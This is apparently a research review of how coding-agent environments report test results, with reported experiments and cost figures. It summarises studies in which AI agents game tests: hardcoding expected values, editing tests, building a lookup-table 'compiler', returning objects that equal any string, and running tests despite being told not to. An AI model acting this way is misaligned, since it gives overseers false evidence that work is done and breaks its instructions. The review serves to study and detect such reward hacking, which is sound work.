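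Other results on traces are also mixed. Adnan and Kuhn cite an experiment by Haque, Babkin and colleagues in which prompts with traces beat prompts without them in only two of six configurations. Wu (2026), in *From Guessing to Seeing*, warns that a single model reading a trace tends to settle on one explanation and write a patch that fits the trace and the tests by coincidence. Wu's system therefore uses several agents to check each patch against the recorded values. It correctly fixed 392 bugs in Defects4J, a collection of real Java bugs, but this total doesn't separate the effect of the traces from the effect of the extra checking.

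### What a trace costs and when to use one

Total tokens equal the number of calls to the model times the average tokens per call, so a trace that makes the average call $\rho$ times as long saves tokens only if it cuts the number of calls by more than $1 - 1/\rho$. On BigCodeBench, one trace raised the average call from 1,795 tokens to 2,061, a $\rho$ of 1.15. The number of calls had to fall by more than 13% to save tokens, and it fell by 16%.

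| Change in total tokens from the ordinary loop | BigCodeBench | HumanEval | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| one trace | −3.9% | −16.0% | +16.7% |
| all traces | +28.2% | +19.1% | +48.9% |

The savings in the first row are probably inflated. Adnan and Kuhn selected tasks on which the ordinary loop had used all six calls, so any method that solved a few of them early would need fewer calls. Resampling uses fewer tokens per call than either kind of trace.

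Adnan and Kuhn recommend tracing only failed assertions, showing one trace at a time, and resampling when the failing test is hidden or the task is a contest problem. Their evidence is thin because they ran each configuration once, on a single family of models from 2024, and tested only short Python functions. The advice is still a sensible starting point for an environment whose tasks resemble those in BigCodeBench, where the usual fault may be a small mistake in a program that takes the right approach.

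A failed assertion doesn't show whether the program contains a small mistake or takes the wrong approach. An environment can check this with little compute by showing the policy one trace, then restarting from the task text if the next program is no better. The trace should come from a visible test that doesn't set the reward, because a trace of a reward test would reveal that test's input to the policy.

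## Giving the model no test results at all

An environment that sends no failure messages cannot reveal its reward tests through them. But "no test results" can describe three arrangements, and the policy can learn different things about its median function in each.

| Arrangement | What the policy can learn during the attempt |
|---|---|
| it cannot run code | whatever it can work out by rereading the task and its program |
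| it can run code but has no supplied tests | that `median([1, 2, 3, 10])` returns 3 and `median([])` crashes, but not what the task's author expects |
| the supplied tests run only after the attempt ends | nothing from those tests |

An environment that saves its tests for the end can still let the model run code while it works. In SWE-bench, for example, the model can run the project's code and existing tests, and the benchmark then scores the final patch with tests the model never sees. In training, the results of those hidden tests would still set the reward.

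A model can learn a lot from reading code alone. Ugare and Chandra (2026), in *Agentic Code Reasoning*, gave Claude Opus 4.5 pairs of patches for the same bug and asked whether both would get the same test results. The model could read the project and the tests but not run them. On 170 deliberately difficult pairs, it was right 78% of the time with ordinary reasoning and 89% when the prompt made it trace each test step by step. In one pair, the model assumed that a patch's call to `format()` used Python's built-in function, but the file defined its own `format()`, which expected a date, so the call would have crashed. Running the patch once would have exposed the mistake. A policy that can't run code and has no tests to read has even less information than this model had.

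### Repairing bugs with and without running code

*To Run or Not to Run* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much coding agents gain from running code. It used 200 tasks, the first 100 each from SWE-bench Lite and SWE-bench Verified. The agents were Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5, Codex with GPT-5.2, and OpenCode with the much weaker Qwen2.5-Coder-32B.

In the prohibited mode, the prompt told the agent not to run tests or project scripts, and the environment had a bare Python interpreter without the project's dependencies. In the unrestricted mode, the agent could run anything except the official tests. Three modes in between gave it a budget of one test run, a budget of three, or a reminder that each run has a cost. The table compares the prohibited and unrestricted modes. Each row covers 100 tasks, and the last two columns show how much the prohibition changed token use and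 time.

| Agent and subset | Solved, prohibited | Solved, unrestricted | Tokens | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Lite | 63 | 64 | −56% | −48% |
| Claude Code, Verified | 64 | 67 | −62% | −54% |
| Codex, Lite | 74 | 73 | −14% | −8% |
| Codex, Verified | 73 | 75 | −1% | 0% |
| OpenCode, Lite | 7 | 6 | −26% | −43% |
| OpenCode, Verified | 13 | 14 | −68% | −67% |

None of the differences in solved tasks is statistically significant. Running code raised the share of tasks solved by an average of 1.25 percentage points across Claude Code and Codex, but with so few tasks, the true benefit could be around four points.

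Despite the prohibition, Claude Code still tried to run tests about 0.8 times per task and got a usable result about 0.4 times, compared with about five in the unrestricted mode. When Lin and colleagues blocked the test commands outright on the Verified tasks, Claude Code solved 63 of them, four fewer than with free access.

Codex solved only 68 of the Lite tasks with a budget of one test run, fewer than with none. OpenCode got its best results with that budget, solving 14 and 17 tasks. Lin and colleagues explain that in the unrestricted mode, test output filled the small model's context, and it often submitted no patch. But nothing enforced the budget, and OpenCode still attempted 11 to 13 test runs per task, about as many as with no limit, or more. Its better results therefore can't come from running fewer tests.

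Agents often made no further changes after running code. In the unrestricted mode, Claude Code changed its code after a test run on 67.5% of tasks, OpenCode on 45.6% and Codex on 31%. These figures include runs that reproduced the bug before the agent had edited anything, so they overstate how often a test result led to a revision. Claude Code made only one edit on 54% of tasks, and Codex on 60.5%.

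The tests that agents chose to run were also a poor guide to the final result. Lin and colleagues found that, among failed tasks where the agent had tested its patch, at least one test run had passed in 65 of 80 cases for Claude Code (81%) and in all 52 for Codex. The figure for OpenCode was only 10 of 90, because its weaker model seldom got any test to pass. These counts include any case with a single passing run after the first edit, so the agents did not necessarily submit with every test passing. Even so, the gap between these passes and the final results is large enough to show that a policy without the official results can easily treat a task as finished when it isn't.

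Running code probably looks less useful on SWE-bench than it would elsewhere, for two reasons. First, the repairs are often small, and the bug report describes what is wrong. Cuadron and Gupta report in a later benchmark paper that the median reference fix in the Verified subset changes seven lines. Second, a model can remember a fix from its training data, in which case it needs no feedback. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) calls the benchmark "increasingly contaminated", meaning that its tasks have appeared in training data.

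Lin and colleagues reply that Qwen2.5-Coder's training data predates the Verified subset, and that agents seldom wrote identical patches in the two modes. But the subset consists of older public bugs, so the training data could still include their fixes.

### Tests that the policy writes itself

A policy that can run code can make up for missing tests by writing its own. It chooses an input and an expected output, and can read the full traceback if the test fails. The traceback would be the same whatever the hidden tests contained, so it reveals nothing about them and adds nothing to the counting bound from earlier.

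The weakness is that the policy's own tests repeat its misunderstandings. If it takes the upper middle element as the median of an even-length list, it will write `assert median([1, 2, 3, 10]) == 3`, and the faulty program will pass.

Agents differ greatly in how often they write their own tests. In *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) analyzed 5,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified. GPT-5.2 solved 71.8% of the tasks and wrote test files on 2.4%, while Kimi K2 Thinking solved 63.4% and wrote them on 97.6%. The agents mostly used these files to see what the code did, with more statements that print values than assertions that check them, by about four to one for Claude Opus 4.5.

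The researchers then changed the prompts. When asked to write tests, GPT-5.2 still solved 359 of 500 tasks but used 20% more output tokens. When asked not to write test files, Kimi K2 Thinking used half as many input tokens and solved 304 tasks instead of 317. DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner solved 291 instead of 300 under the same instruction. Neither drop is statistically significant, but the data are also consistent with a true loss of six points for either model. All the agents could still run the project's existing tests, so these results measure the value of additional test files, not of testing in general.

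Chen, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisit Self-Debugging with Self-Generated Tests for Code Generation*, studied models that had only their own tests. Each of four models wrote a program and ten tests from the task description. If the program failed any test, the model revised it, for up to two rounds. Before each revision, the model read either a verdict or the failing input with its expected and actual values. The table shows the percentage of HumanEval tasks solved at the start, scored with an extended set of tests, and the change in percentage points after two rounds. The last column comes from the study's preprint, which repeated the experiment with correct tests.

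| Model | Start | Own tests, verdict | Own tests, details | Own tests, trace only | Correct tests, details |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.8 | −1.2 | −2.4 | +0.6 | +4.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 89.0 | −2.4 | −9.7 | −1.8 | +5.5 |
| Llama 3 70B | 73.8 | −4.3 | −6.7 | +0.6 | +7.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 81.7 | −2.4 | −6.1 | +0.6 | +2.4 |

With correct tests, details helped every model. With the models' own tests, details made every model worse, and by more than a verdict did.

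The damage came from wrong expected values. GPT-4o gave the right value in 90% of its HumanEval tests, but it got all ten tests for a task right on only 59% of tasks. Independent errors would have made that figure about 35%, so the errors cluster, as they would if misreading a task led to several wrong tests. One wrong test is enough to fail a correct program. GPT-4o's first programs failed its own tests on 43% of the tasks, and about three quarters of those programs were correct. For these, the model had to recognize that the test was wrong and leave the program alone. A specific wrong value makes this harder than a bare "incorrect", because it gives the model something to match.

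On harder tasks, a failed test is more likely to mean a real bug because more of the programs are wrong. On the medium-difficulty problems in LiveCodeBench, about 70% of the GPT-4o programs that failed their own tests were wrong. One round of verdicts raised GPT-4o's score on these problems from 33.1% to 41.1%, while failure details raised it only to 36.0%.

The "trace only" column shows a variant that the researchers call in-execution self-debugging. The model sees the test's input and the values of the variables as the program runs, but not the expected value or a verdict, so it has to judge for itself whether the calculation is right. The expected value is the least reliable part of the test. At least 91% of the inputs that the models wrote for HumanEval and MBPP were valid, but as few as 77% of the expected values were right. After two rounds, all four models scored 0.5 to 1.6 points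 higher on LiveCodeBench than at the start. These gains are small, and a 0.6-point change on HumanEval is a single task. The main benefit of showing only the trace is avoiding the harm that wrong expected values caused.

All four of those models date from 2024, but newer ones still write unreliable tests. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) had four recent models write test suites for changes to real Python projects, working only from the specification. The developers' own correct code passed 56% of the suites by Claude Fable 5 and 30% of those by GPT-5.6. Training may improve this, and *ExecCritic* (2026) trains models to write tests as well as code.

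### Which hidden requirements belong in the task text

Cuadron and Gupta also measured what agents gain from seeing tests of behavior that already works. Their benchmark consists of chains of 20 requests, each asking for a change to the same project. In one experiment, the agent worked on a request in a project that already passed the tests for all the earlier requests. They ran the agent once with the developers' tests for those earlier requests in the project's files, and once without them. The tests for the new behavior stayed hidden both times.

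Making the earlier tests visible raised success by 4 to 5 percentage points for GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5. Both models already succeeded about 93–95% of the time without those tests, so the gain amounts to more than half of their failures. Technical problems made the results for two other models impossible to compare. *Can Old Tests Do New Tricks for Resolving SWE Issues?* (2025) also reports a gain. When two agents were given a small, relevant selection of a project's existing tests, the share of issues they resolved rose by 8.0–9.4%.

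Cuadron and Gupta give two reasons for the gain. The first is protection against regressions, changes that break something that used to work. When agents worked through whole chains without feedback, regressions were the most common cause of the first failure, and they usually broke behavior the agent itself had built for an earlier request. The second is that the old tests contain names, function signatures and conventions that the hidden tests depend on. The experiment can't show how much of the gain comes from each.

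Regression tests are fairly safe to show, because the code already passes them and a policy gains nothing by hardcoding their answers unless its own edit makes them fail. But if the policy needs an old test to find out what to call a new function, the task text is incomplete and should include that name.

Under Cuadron and Gupta's useful criterion, a complete specification should give a competent engineer all the publicly relevant behavior that the hidden tests require, including function names, inputs and outputs, ordering, exceptions and edge cases, without dictating how the code works inside. For the median function, the specification should give the function's name and state that an empty list returns `None`. It doesn't have to mention `[1, 2, 3, 10]`, or even the rule for even lengths, which is part of the usual definition.

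Meeting this standard takes work. The researchers had three models compare each specification with its hidden tests. In the first round, all three accepted only about three quarters of the specifications. After rewriting and filtering, a model that re-examined failed requests still attributed 795 of 4,787 failures (17%) to tests that were stricter than the specification or contradicted it. SWE-Bench Pro has similar problems. OpenAI audited it in July 2026 and judged about 30% of its tasks broken, some because of underspecified or misleading prompts.

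A designer can look for omissions in a task's text by having strong models attempt the task without feedback. If they all fail the same hidden test, either the task is hard or the text leaves something out, and comparing the test with the text usually shows which. Cuadron and Gupta used a version of this check before releasing their benchmark.

### When to report nothing

Reporting no test results gives the strongest protection against copying within an attempt. The policy has no expected values to return and no results to guide a search for a passing answer. Hiding the tests sharply reduced cheating in *ImpossibleBench*, a benchmark designed to elicit cheating. The protection disappears if the policy can open the test files.

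How much withholding test results hurts performance depends on the task. For small repairs with a clear bug report, Lin and colleagues found little loss even when agents could run hardly any of the project's code. In *Building to the Test*, which used a larger task with many unstated details, agents without test results scored well below those that used the tests.

Giving the model no test results also lets mistakes accumulate when later work depends on earlier work. Cuadron and Gupta's ten agents completed an average of 51% of their chains of requests without feedback. When the researchers told an agent after each failed request only that verification had failed, and gave it one chance to repair its work, completion rose to 59%. Restarting an agent on the same code without the message did not help, so the information itself seems to matter. But the repairs also increased, by 3 to 9 percentage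 points, the share of chains in which an agent broke a working test.

Without feedback, even a careful policy has to guess at a requirement that appears only in the hidden tests, such as what `median([])` should return. If some of its attempts return `None` and are rewarded, training makes that guess more likely. The policy then learns the expected value through weight updates instead of from a failure message, and it may go on returning `None` in other tasks where it should raise an error.

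## How revealed test values end up hardcoded

A policy may need many attempts to guess what `median([])` should return. A failure message that prints the input and the expected value reveals the answer immediately, but also gives the policy enough information to hardcode the test.

### From a failed repair to a special case

Hardcoding often begins after honest attempts have failed. Suppose the environment tests the original median function and prints `median([1, 2, 3, 10]): expected 2.5, got 3`. The policy averages the middle two elements of every list, which breaks the tests on odd-length lists. Its next attempt fails too. By now the same input and expected value have appeared in its context several times, and it can make that test pass for certain by adding `if xs == [1, 2, 3, 10]: return 2.5`.

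This program gets the same reward as an honest repair that passes the same tests, because the reward depends on the test results, not the code. Suppose only the printed tests set the reward, and the next honest attempt passes them with probability $p$. A program with a special case for each test earns the full reward almost every time, so its advantage over the honest attempt is about $1-p$. That is small for the median, which most models can compute, and large for a contest problem that the policy can't solve. The policy doesn't have to reason about this, because any process that selects programs by their test scores will favor the special cases.

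*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026), which had coding agents build 30 large programs, found an extreme example. When asked to build a C compiler, OpenAI's Codex ran the visible test programs through GCC, a real compiler already on the machine, and stored the outputs in a 2,900-line lookup table. Its "compiler" computed a hash (a short fingerprint) of the source code it received, looked up the stored output and produced a program that printed it. This compiler passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones.

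Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. The software managing the run chose between programs by their visible scores, so it chose the lookup table. The experiment didn't involve training a model, but a reward based on the visible tests would also have favored the lookup table.

### What makes hardcoding pay

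A special case earns reward only under three conditions. First, the policy has to know the test's input and expected value. It may get both from a failure message or the test file, or it may work out the expected value itself. Codex got its values from GCC, so hiding the expected outputs would not have stopped it.

Second, the tests have to stay the same between attempts. If the environment generated new random lists for every run, the policy would probably never see `[1, 2, 3, 10]` again, and its special case would be useless. The designer would need a trusted solution to compute the expected values for the new lists.

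Third, the tests that set the reward have to overlap with those the policy has read. In *COBALT*, only hidden tests set the reward, so a special case for the public test earns nothing. Requiring both visible and hidden tests to pass, as *RLEF* does, also keeps hardcoding from being rewarded if the hidden tests cover the same behavior. But if none of the hidden tests used an even-length list, a median function with special cases for the visible even-length lists would still get full reward.

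### When a value from a test belongs in the program

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, which Taucher (2025) quotes in an online discussion, describes hardcoding as writing solutions that "directly output expected values" and special-casing as writing "insufficiently general solutions". In practice the two overlap, since the usual way to output an expected value is to add a special case for its input.

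A program can contain values copied from a test without being less general. A function that returns the number of days in a month can use a table of twelve numbers (plus a rule for leap years), even if the tests check every entry. A line that returns `None` for an empty list is also a legitimate fix, even if the policy learned the value from a failure message. One way to judge such code is by whether the special case covers every input that its rule applies to. There is only one empty list, so the line for it meets this standard. A line for `[1, 2, 3, 10]` does not, because it covers just one of the infinitely many lists that the rule for even-length lists applies to.

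*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2026) describes two harder cases. In the first, the tests required an exact number of decimal places, which varied by answer. Claude's program computed each answer, then compared it with known test values to decide how many decimal places to print. The researchers did not count this as cheating, because the program solved the problem and hardcoded only the format.

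In the second, the problem asked for any pair of numbers with a certain property. For the input 1, a huge number of pairs are correct, but the test accepted only (20250126, 1). A program that correctly solves the problem has almost no chance of producing that pair, so a policy can pass only by hardcoding it or changing the test. A designer can remove this incentive by replacing the fixed answer with code that checks whether a pair has the property.

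### Tests that contradict the task

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) avoids most of these judgments by changing the tests so that no program that follows the specification can pass. The one-off version of each task changes one expected value, as if a median test required `median([1, 2, 3, 10])` to equal 3.5 instead of 2.5. The conflicting version keeps the original test and adds a second one that contradicts it. The benchmark includes both versions of 349 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and 103 hard problems from LiveCodeBench.

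The models had instructions not to modify the tests, and to stop and explain if a test contradicted the task. A pass therefore nearly always means the model followed the tests instead of its instructions. GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off tasks and 54% of the conflicting tasks from SWE-bench, but only 2.9% of the one-off tasks from LiveCodeBench.

Not all of these passes came from hardcoding. In the conflicting version, an ordinary lookup table can't work because the same input needs two different answers. Claude Sonnet 3.7 passed one task by counting calls to a function and returning a different database name on the second call. GPT-5 returned an object that compared as equal to any string. Simple special cases do work in the one-off version. OpenAI's models used them for most of their passes there, while the Claude models and Qwen3-Coder mostly edited the tests. *Pressure, Context, and Machine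 Self-Control* (2026) distinguishes special-casing from test editing on similar tasks by restoring the original tests before scoring. A program that still passes the contradictory test probably contains a special case.

Zhong and colleagues also varied the models' access to the tests. In the main experiment, models could read and edit the tests. Making the tests read-only prevented editing without hurting performance on the original tasks, but models could still add special cases. Hiding the tests reduced successful cheating to nearly zero but also lowered performance on the original tasks.

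The result for hidden tests partly follows from the design. A model that can't read the altered test can't tell that it requires 3.5, so it would fail even if it tried to cheat. The few programs that passed were mostly written to accept several possible behaviors. The experiment shows that hiding tests removes the opportunity to cheat, but not that it reduces a model's tendency to cheat.

### More attempts, and a way to stop

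Allowing several submissions, with feedback after each failure, increased both honest success and cheating. Averaged over the models, the pass rate on the original SWE-bench tasks rose from 80% to 83%, and the cheating rate on the conflicting tasks rose from 33% to 38%. Zhong and colleagues suggest that models become more inclined to cheat after their legitimate attempts fail.

This tradeoff gets worse as more tasks have faulty tests. If 50 tasks in every 1,000 were faulty, the same changes would lead to nearly 30 more passes on sound tasks and two or three more cheats on faulty ones. If 300 were faulty, roughly the share that OpenAI judged broken in SWE-Bench Pro, there would be 21 more passes and 15 more cheats.

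These estimates are probably too favorable to feedback, because some of the extra passes on sound tasks may also be cheats. Zhong and colleagues examined passing programs that an automated monitor had flagged on the original benchmarks, and most were real cheats. The experiment also changed the number of attempts and the amount of feedback together, so it can't show how much the detail in each message mattered.

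Giving models a way to report a faulty task had a much larger effect. When they could ask for human help and end the task by submitting a phrase, GPT-5's cheating rate on the conflicting tasks fell from 54% to 9%, and o3's fell from 49% to 12%. Claude Opus 4.1's rate changed much less. Much of the OpenAI models' cheating therefore seems to have depended on having to keep submitting programs when none could pass without cheating. The option slightly lowered performance on the original tasks.

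The wording of the prompt mattered too. On the conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time with a loose prompt but only 1% of the time with a strict one that told it to stop if it found a flawed test. On SWE-bench, the strict prompt lowered the rate only from 66% to 54%.

Anthropic has reported how newer models performed on its own impossible coding problems. The table combines figures from *Reward Hacking*, which summarizes the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, and from All Things How, a technology site that covered the system card for Claude Opus 4.7.

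| Model | Cheating rate by default | With a prompt against cheating |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 45% | 37.5% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 37.5% | 20% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 45% | 12.5% |

Opus 4.7 was as likely to cheat by default as Opus 4.6 but responded much better to the instruction. All the rates are multiples of 2.5%, which would fit a test of only 40 attempts. In that case, the default rates differ by three attempts. The figures cover cheating in general by models from the first half of 2026, so they don't show how often current models hardcode.

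### Hardcoding when an honest solution exists

Most training tasks can be solved honestly, so hardcoding rates on impossible tasks are weak evidence of how often a policy would hardcode in practice. Gabor and colleagues tested three coding agents on 154 hard problems from LiveCodeBench. Each agent had ten minutes and a script that ran its program on the visible tests. The script stopped at the first failure and printed the input, the actual output and the expected output. Agents could also open the test file.

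Nine problems were ambiguous, meaning that the tests rejected some valid answers or contradicted the problem statement. The table shows how many programs of each kind the agents submitted. A heuristic program works on many inputs without solving the problem in general, for example by searching exhaustively on small inputs and always returning 0 on large ones.

| Program | Codex (GPT-5) | Claude Code (Sonnet 4) | Gemini CLI (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
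|---|---|---|---|
| hardcoded, 145 clear problems | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| heuristic, 145 clear problems | 1 | 30 | 0 |
| hardcoded, 9 ambiguous problems | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| heuristic, 9 ambiguous problems | 1 | 2 | 0 |

Hardcoding was rare on the clear problems, even though the agents could read the test values and failed many of them. Claude Code solved only 42% of these problems honestly, and it was ten times as likely to submit a heuristic program as a hardcoded one. A reward based on visible tests could reinforce both kinds of program.

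Hardcoding was much more common on the ambiguous problems, and it was also more common there than on the impossible versions of LiveCodeBench tasks, where GPT-5 cheated about 0% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4 about 5% in a comparable setup. Gabor and colleagues suggest that models are more willing to hardcode an answer that is valid but arbitrary than one that is wrong. But the prompts also differed, and nine problems are too few for precise rates. Still, a designer could probably prevent a lot of hardcoding by correcting tests that reject valid answers.

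Gabor and colleagues later tested more models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, in the same setup. They found no clear trend in cheating over time across all models, but it declined among Anthropic's reasoning models. Since newer models can solve more of these problems without cheating, the decline may only mean that they now cheat on harder tasks instead.

*Coding or Cheating?* (2026) offers some support for this. It tested eight models on twenty tasks, and more of the models tended to cheat on tasks at the edge of what they could solve. Zhong and colleagues found the opposite pattern, with more cheating on the impossible versions of easier tasks.

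The two results can both be right. On a solvable task, difficulty determines whether honest attempts fail and give the policy a reason to cheat. Honest attempts at an impossible task always fail, so difficulty there mainly affects how hard it is to cheat. An agent may need to understand a complicated project before it can write a special case that works.

### What held-out tests catch and miss

Gabor and colleagues held out a random 30% of each problem's tests, up to ten, and ran them after the agent finished. Fourteen programs passed all the visible tests but failed at least one held-out test. Human reviewers judged seven to be hardcoded, three heuristic and four honest. Three of the honest programs used algorithms that were too slow, and the fourth missed an edge case.

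This check found 7 of the 13 hardcoded programs that the reviewers confirmed. Three of the other six also passed the held-out tests, all on ambiguous problems. The remaining three failed some visible tests. In two of these, Claude had hardcoded the answers to a few tests of a clear problem but could not pass the rest. An investigator who examines only programs that pass every visible test would miss such attempts. The true total could be higher, because the reviewers looked mainly at programs that an automated check had flagged.

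Held-out tests work better for setting a reward than for detecting every attempt. No hardcoded program passed all the tests on a clear problem, so a binary reward that included the held-out tests would have given these programs no reward. A pass-rate reward would have given them partial credit. Three of Claude's heuristic programs passed every test because the test suites lacked the inputs that would have exposed them.

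### Does a held-out gap prove cheating?

Zhao and colleagues measured cheating by the held-out gap. Their tasks range from a parser for the JSON data format to an operating system kernel, with an average of 59 visible and 93 held-out tests per task. Each visible test checks one feature, while most held-out tests combine several. For a database, separate visible tests might check joining two tables and grouping rows, while a held-out test does both in one query.

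The agents passed nearly all the visible tests on most tasks, but their gaps varied widely. Among the runs with the largest gaps, the gap grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in the size of the reference program. Zhao and colleagues argue that the task descriptions already require the features to work together, so any positive gap shows the agent has gamed the visible tests.

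That conclusion is too strong, because combining features is harder than implementing them separately. Suppose a program with no hardcoded values handles each feature correctly 97% of the time, and its mistakes are independent. It would pass about 97% of the visible tests, which cover one feature each, but only $0.97^5$, or about 86%, of held-out tests that combine five features, a gap of 11 points.

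The case studies in *SpecBench* also count against this reading. In one database, the agent had written separate code for each type of query, and the parts could not share information about columns. The program passed every visible test but only 35% of the held-out ones. Zhao and colleagues write that the agent was not deliberately cheating, and they found that deliberate exploits like the lookup compiler were rare. Weaker models had larger gaps between visible and held-out scores, as one would expect if many gaps came from unfinished or badly designed programs.

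The clearest counterexample is a C compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 had written under human supervision, using a different test suite. It passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the held-out ones, a gap of 14.5 points, although nobody had used the visible tests to develop it. It failed mostly by accepting invalid programs, such as one with a `break` statement outside a loop.

Zhao and colleagues still count this gap as reward hacking, because the suite used in development contained no invalid programs. But by that reasoning, failing to meet almost any requirement missing from the tests would count as cheating. The agents that wrote compilers for *SpecBench* had a median gap of 55 points, so an omission like this one would explain only part of that gap.

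A small gap doesn't prove honesty either. Some agents' compilers had a gap of zero because they did not work at all.

Zhao and colleagues also tested whether the gap would close if they added visible tests that combined features and left the held-out tests unchanged. On the database task, the gap fell from 35 points to 9, but that task has only 11 held-out tests, so each is worth about nine points. On the C compiler task, the gap grew by 25 points, and on several others it barely changed.

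Their explanation is that extra tests help an agent that can do the work but hasn't understood what is missing, and can hurt when the combinations are too difficult. Extra visible tests also give an agent more to hardcode, and the gap alone doesn't show which of these causes produced it. Splitting the tests at random, as *EvilGenie* does, makes a gap easier to interpret because the two sets should be about equally hard, but someone still has to read the code to identify the cause.

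### Comparing the code with the tests

A reviewer can narrow the search by looking for values that appear in both the program and the tests. *TESTJACK* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) includes this check in its instructions to a language-model agent that audits programs which have passed a benchmark. The agent extracts the literals, meaning the numbers and strings written directly in the code, from the program's changes and from the tests, then judges each value that appears in both. Common values such as 0, an empty string or a standard error message are usually harmless, while an exact expected output or a checksum is suspicious.

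The median function shows why this last step is necessary. The hardcoded version contains 1, 2, 3, 10 and 2.5, all of which appear in the test. But the honest repair also contains 1 and 2, because it checks whether the length is odd and divides by two. Only 3, 10 and 2.5 distinguish the versions, and 3 is too common a number to be strong evidence.

The check can also miss programs that are tailored to the tests. For example, a median function might average the two middle values only when a list has two or four numbers. Its code contains the number 4, but a test can use a list of four numbers without a 4 appearing anywhere in it. A program that reads the expected values from the test file while it runs may contain none of them.

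The auditing agent therefore also changes the inputs slightly and reruns the program. For `[1, 2, 3, 12]`, the correct median function still returns 2.5, while the one with a special case for `[1, 2, 3, 10]` returns 3 again.

Yao and colleagues describe a real match that was hard to judge. The task was to fix how Open Library, an online book catalog, moves users' notes from one record to another. The function had to keep conflicting notes, move the others and report the number of conflicts. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote code that reported 1 whenever there was a conflict, and the official test, which contained exactly one conflict, expected 1.

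This looks like a hardcoded expected value, but the model could have taken the number from the task description, which also used an example with "one failure". Yao and colleagues write that the literal alone does not prove deliberate gaming. Two tests of other behavior showed that the program was wrong. In one, the program should have moved a note that had no conflict, but it abandoned the whole update because another note conflicted. The other test called a helper function that still deleted conflicting notes because the model had left it unchanged.

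## What changes when the model is trained on the feedback

A hardcoded program in a single repair session affects one task. In training, the reward for that program also changes the weights, so the policy becomes more likely to write similar programs for other tasks. Training also repeats the same tasks many times, so the policy can learn facts about the tests that no message contained.

### Many attempts at the same task

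Gehring and colleagues trained the smaller of their two models on about 12,700 problems for 12,000 updates of 256 conversations each, or roughly 240 conversations per problem.

If visible tests set the reward, a policy can learn over many attempts to add a special case whenever a failure message prints an input and its expected value. This earns reward in thousands of tasks, and the policy can do the same in tasks it has never seen. It can also memorize a fact about one test, such as that `median([])` should return `None`, but that fact is useless in other tasks.

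Rewarding lucky guesses is enough to teach such a fact. If the policy returns `None` for an empty list in 1% of its attempts, the chance that at least one of 240 attempts does so is $1 - 0.99^{240}$, or 91%. At 0.1%, the chance is 21%. An expected value like 499999999 is much harder to learn this way, because a policy that can't compute it will almost never guess it.

The form of the reward also affects how easily a policy can learn to hardcode answers. Suppose a task has ten hidden tests with inputs that are easy to guess, each expecting true or false, and the policy fills in a lookup table at random. A binary reward is given only when all ten answers are right, which happens once in 1,024 attempts on average, so the chance of at least one success in 240 attempts is about 21%. A pass-rate reward gives 0.7 for seven right answers and 0.5 for five, so training can improve the table one answer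 at a time.

The earlier counting bound covers a single attempt, so it doesn't limit this leak. Hiding the reward tests doesn't stop it either, because the leaked values come from those tests. A designer can detect the leak only with tests that have never been used to compute the reward, or with new tasks.

### Why the split discourages hardcoding

The training loop in *RLEF* shows the policy its failures on public tests and rewards it only if its last program passes both the public and the private tests. Suppose the median task had one public test, `median([1, 2, 3, 10])`, and the policy's first program returned 3. The message prints the expected value, and the policy adds a special case for that list. Its second program passes the public test, which ends the conversation before the policy can make a third attempt. The environment then runs the private tests, the program fails on other even-length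 lists, and the reward is −1.

Gehring and colleagues used CodeContests. Problems in its validation and test sets have between one and seven public tests, with a median of one, and usually many more private and automatically generated tests. A second reason for the split was that running a few public tests after each program is faster than running the whole suite.

The table shows the percentage of CodeContests test problems that two Llama 3.1 models solved before and after training. Each model wrote either three independent programs or up to three in a conversation with feedback. None of these problems appeared in training.

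| Model | Independent programs | With feedback |
|---|---|---|
| 8B, before training | 11.8 | 10.5 |
| 8B, after training | 9.7 | 16.0 |
| 70B, before training | 26.2 | 27.4 |
| 70B, after training | 30.3 | 40.1 |

Before training, feedback helped the larger model by about one point and slightly hurt the smaller one. After training, it helped by six to ten points. The original models often resubmitted the same program despite a message identifying the error, while the trained models made larger changes and repaired more failures of every type.

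The 8B model got worse at writing independent programs. One possible reason is that the final reward counts toward every program in the conversation. A first program that fails still gets credit if the third succeeds, so training does less to favor getting the first one right. The 70B model improved in both settings, so this can't fully explain the 8B model's decline.

### Does the policy learn to read the message?

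Gehring and colleagues tested whether the gain from feedback could come from more varied attempts. They gave the trained models messages about a wrong program for a different problem, but still ended the conversation when a program passed the real public tests. With these unrelated messages, a single conversation was less likely to produce a correct program, and the loss grew with the number of attempts allowed. But the chance that at least one of ten conversations succeeded fell only slightly. The models were therefore using the real messages to make specific repairs, and they still produced varied programs, some of them correct, when the messages were useless.

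The researchers also trained the 8B model without feedback, with the environment returning only "Give it another try" after every program. This model solved 10.9% of the test problems, compared with 10.5% before training and 16.0% with feedback. The missing feedback may not explain the whole gap between 10.9% and 16.0%, because the model without feedback always wrote three programs, even when an earlier one had passed the public tests, and so could replace a correct program with a wrong one.

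Another experiment added private and generated tests to the feedback, but only after training had finished. The environment ran each program on 20 tests and printed up to eight failures.

| Model and problem set | Feedback from public tests | Feedback from up to 20 tests |
|---|---|---|
| 8B, validation | 17.2 | 18.1 |
| 8B, test | 16.0 | 14.4 |
| 70B, validation | 37.5 | 40.4 |
| 70B, test | 38.0 | 41.2 |

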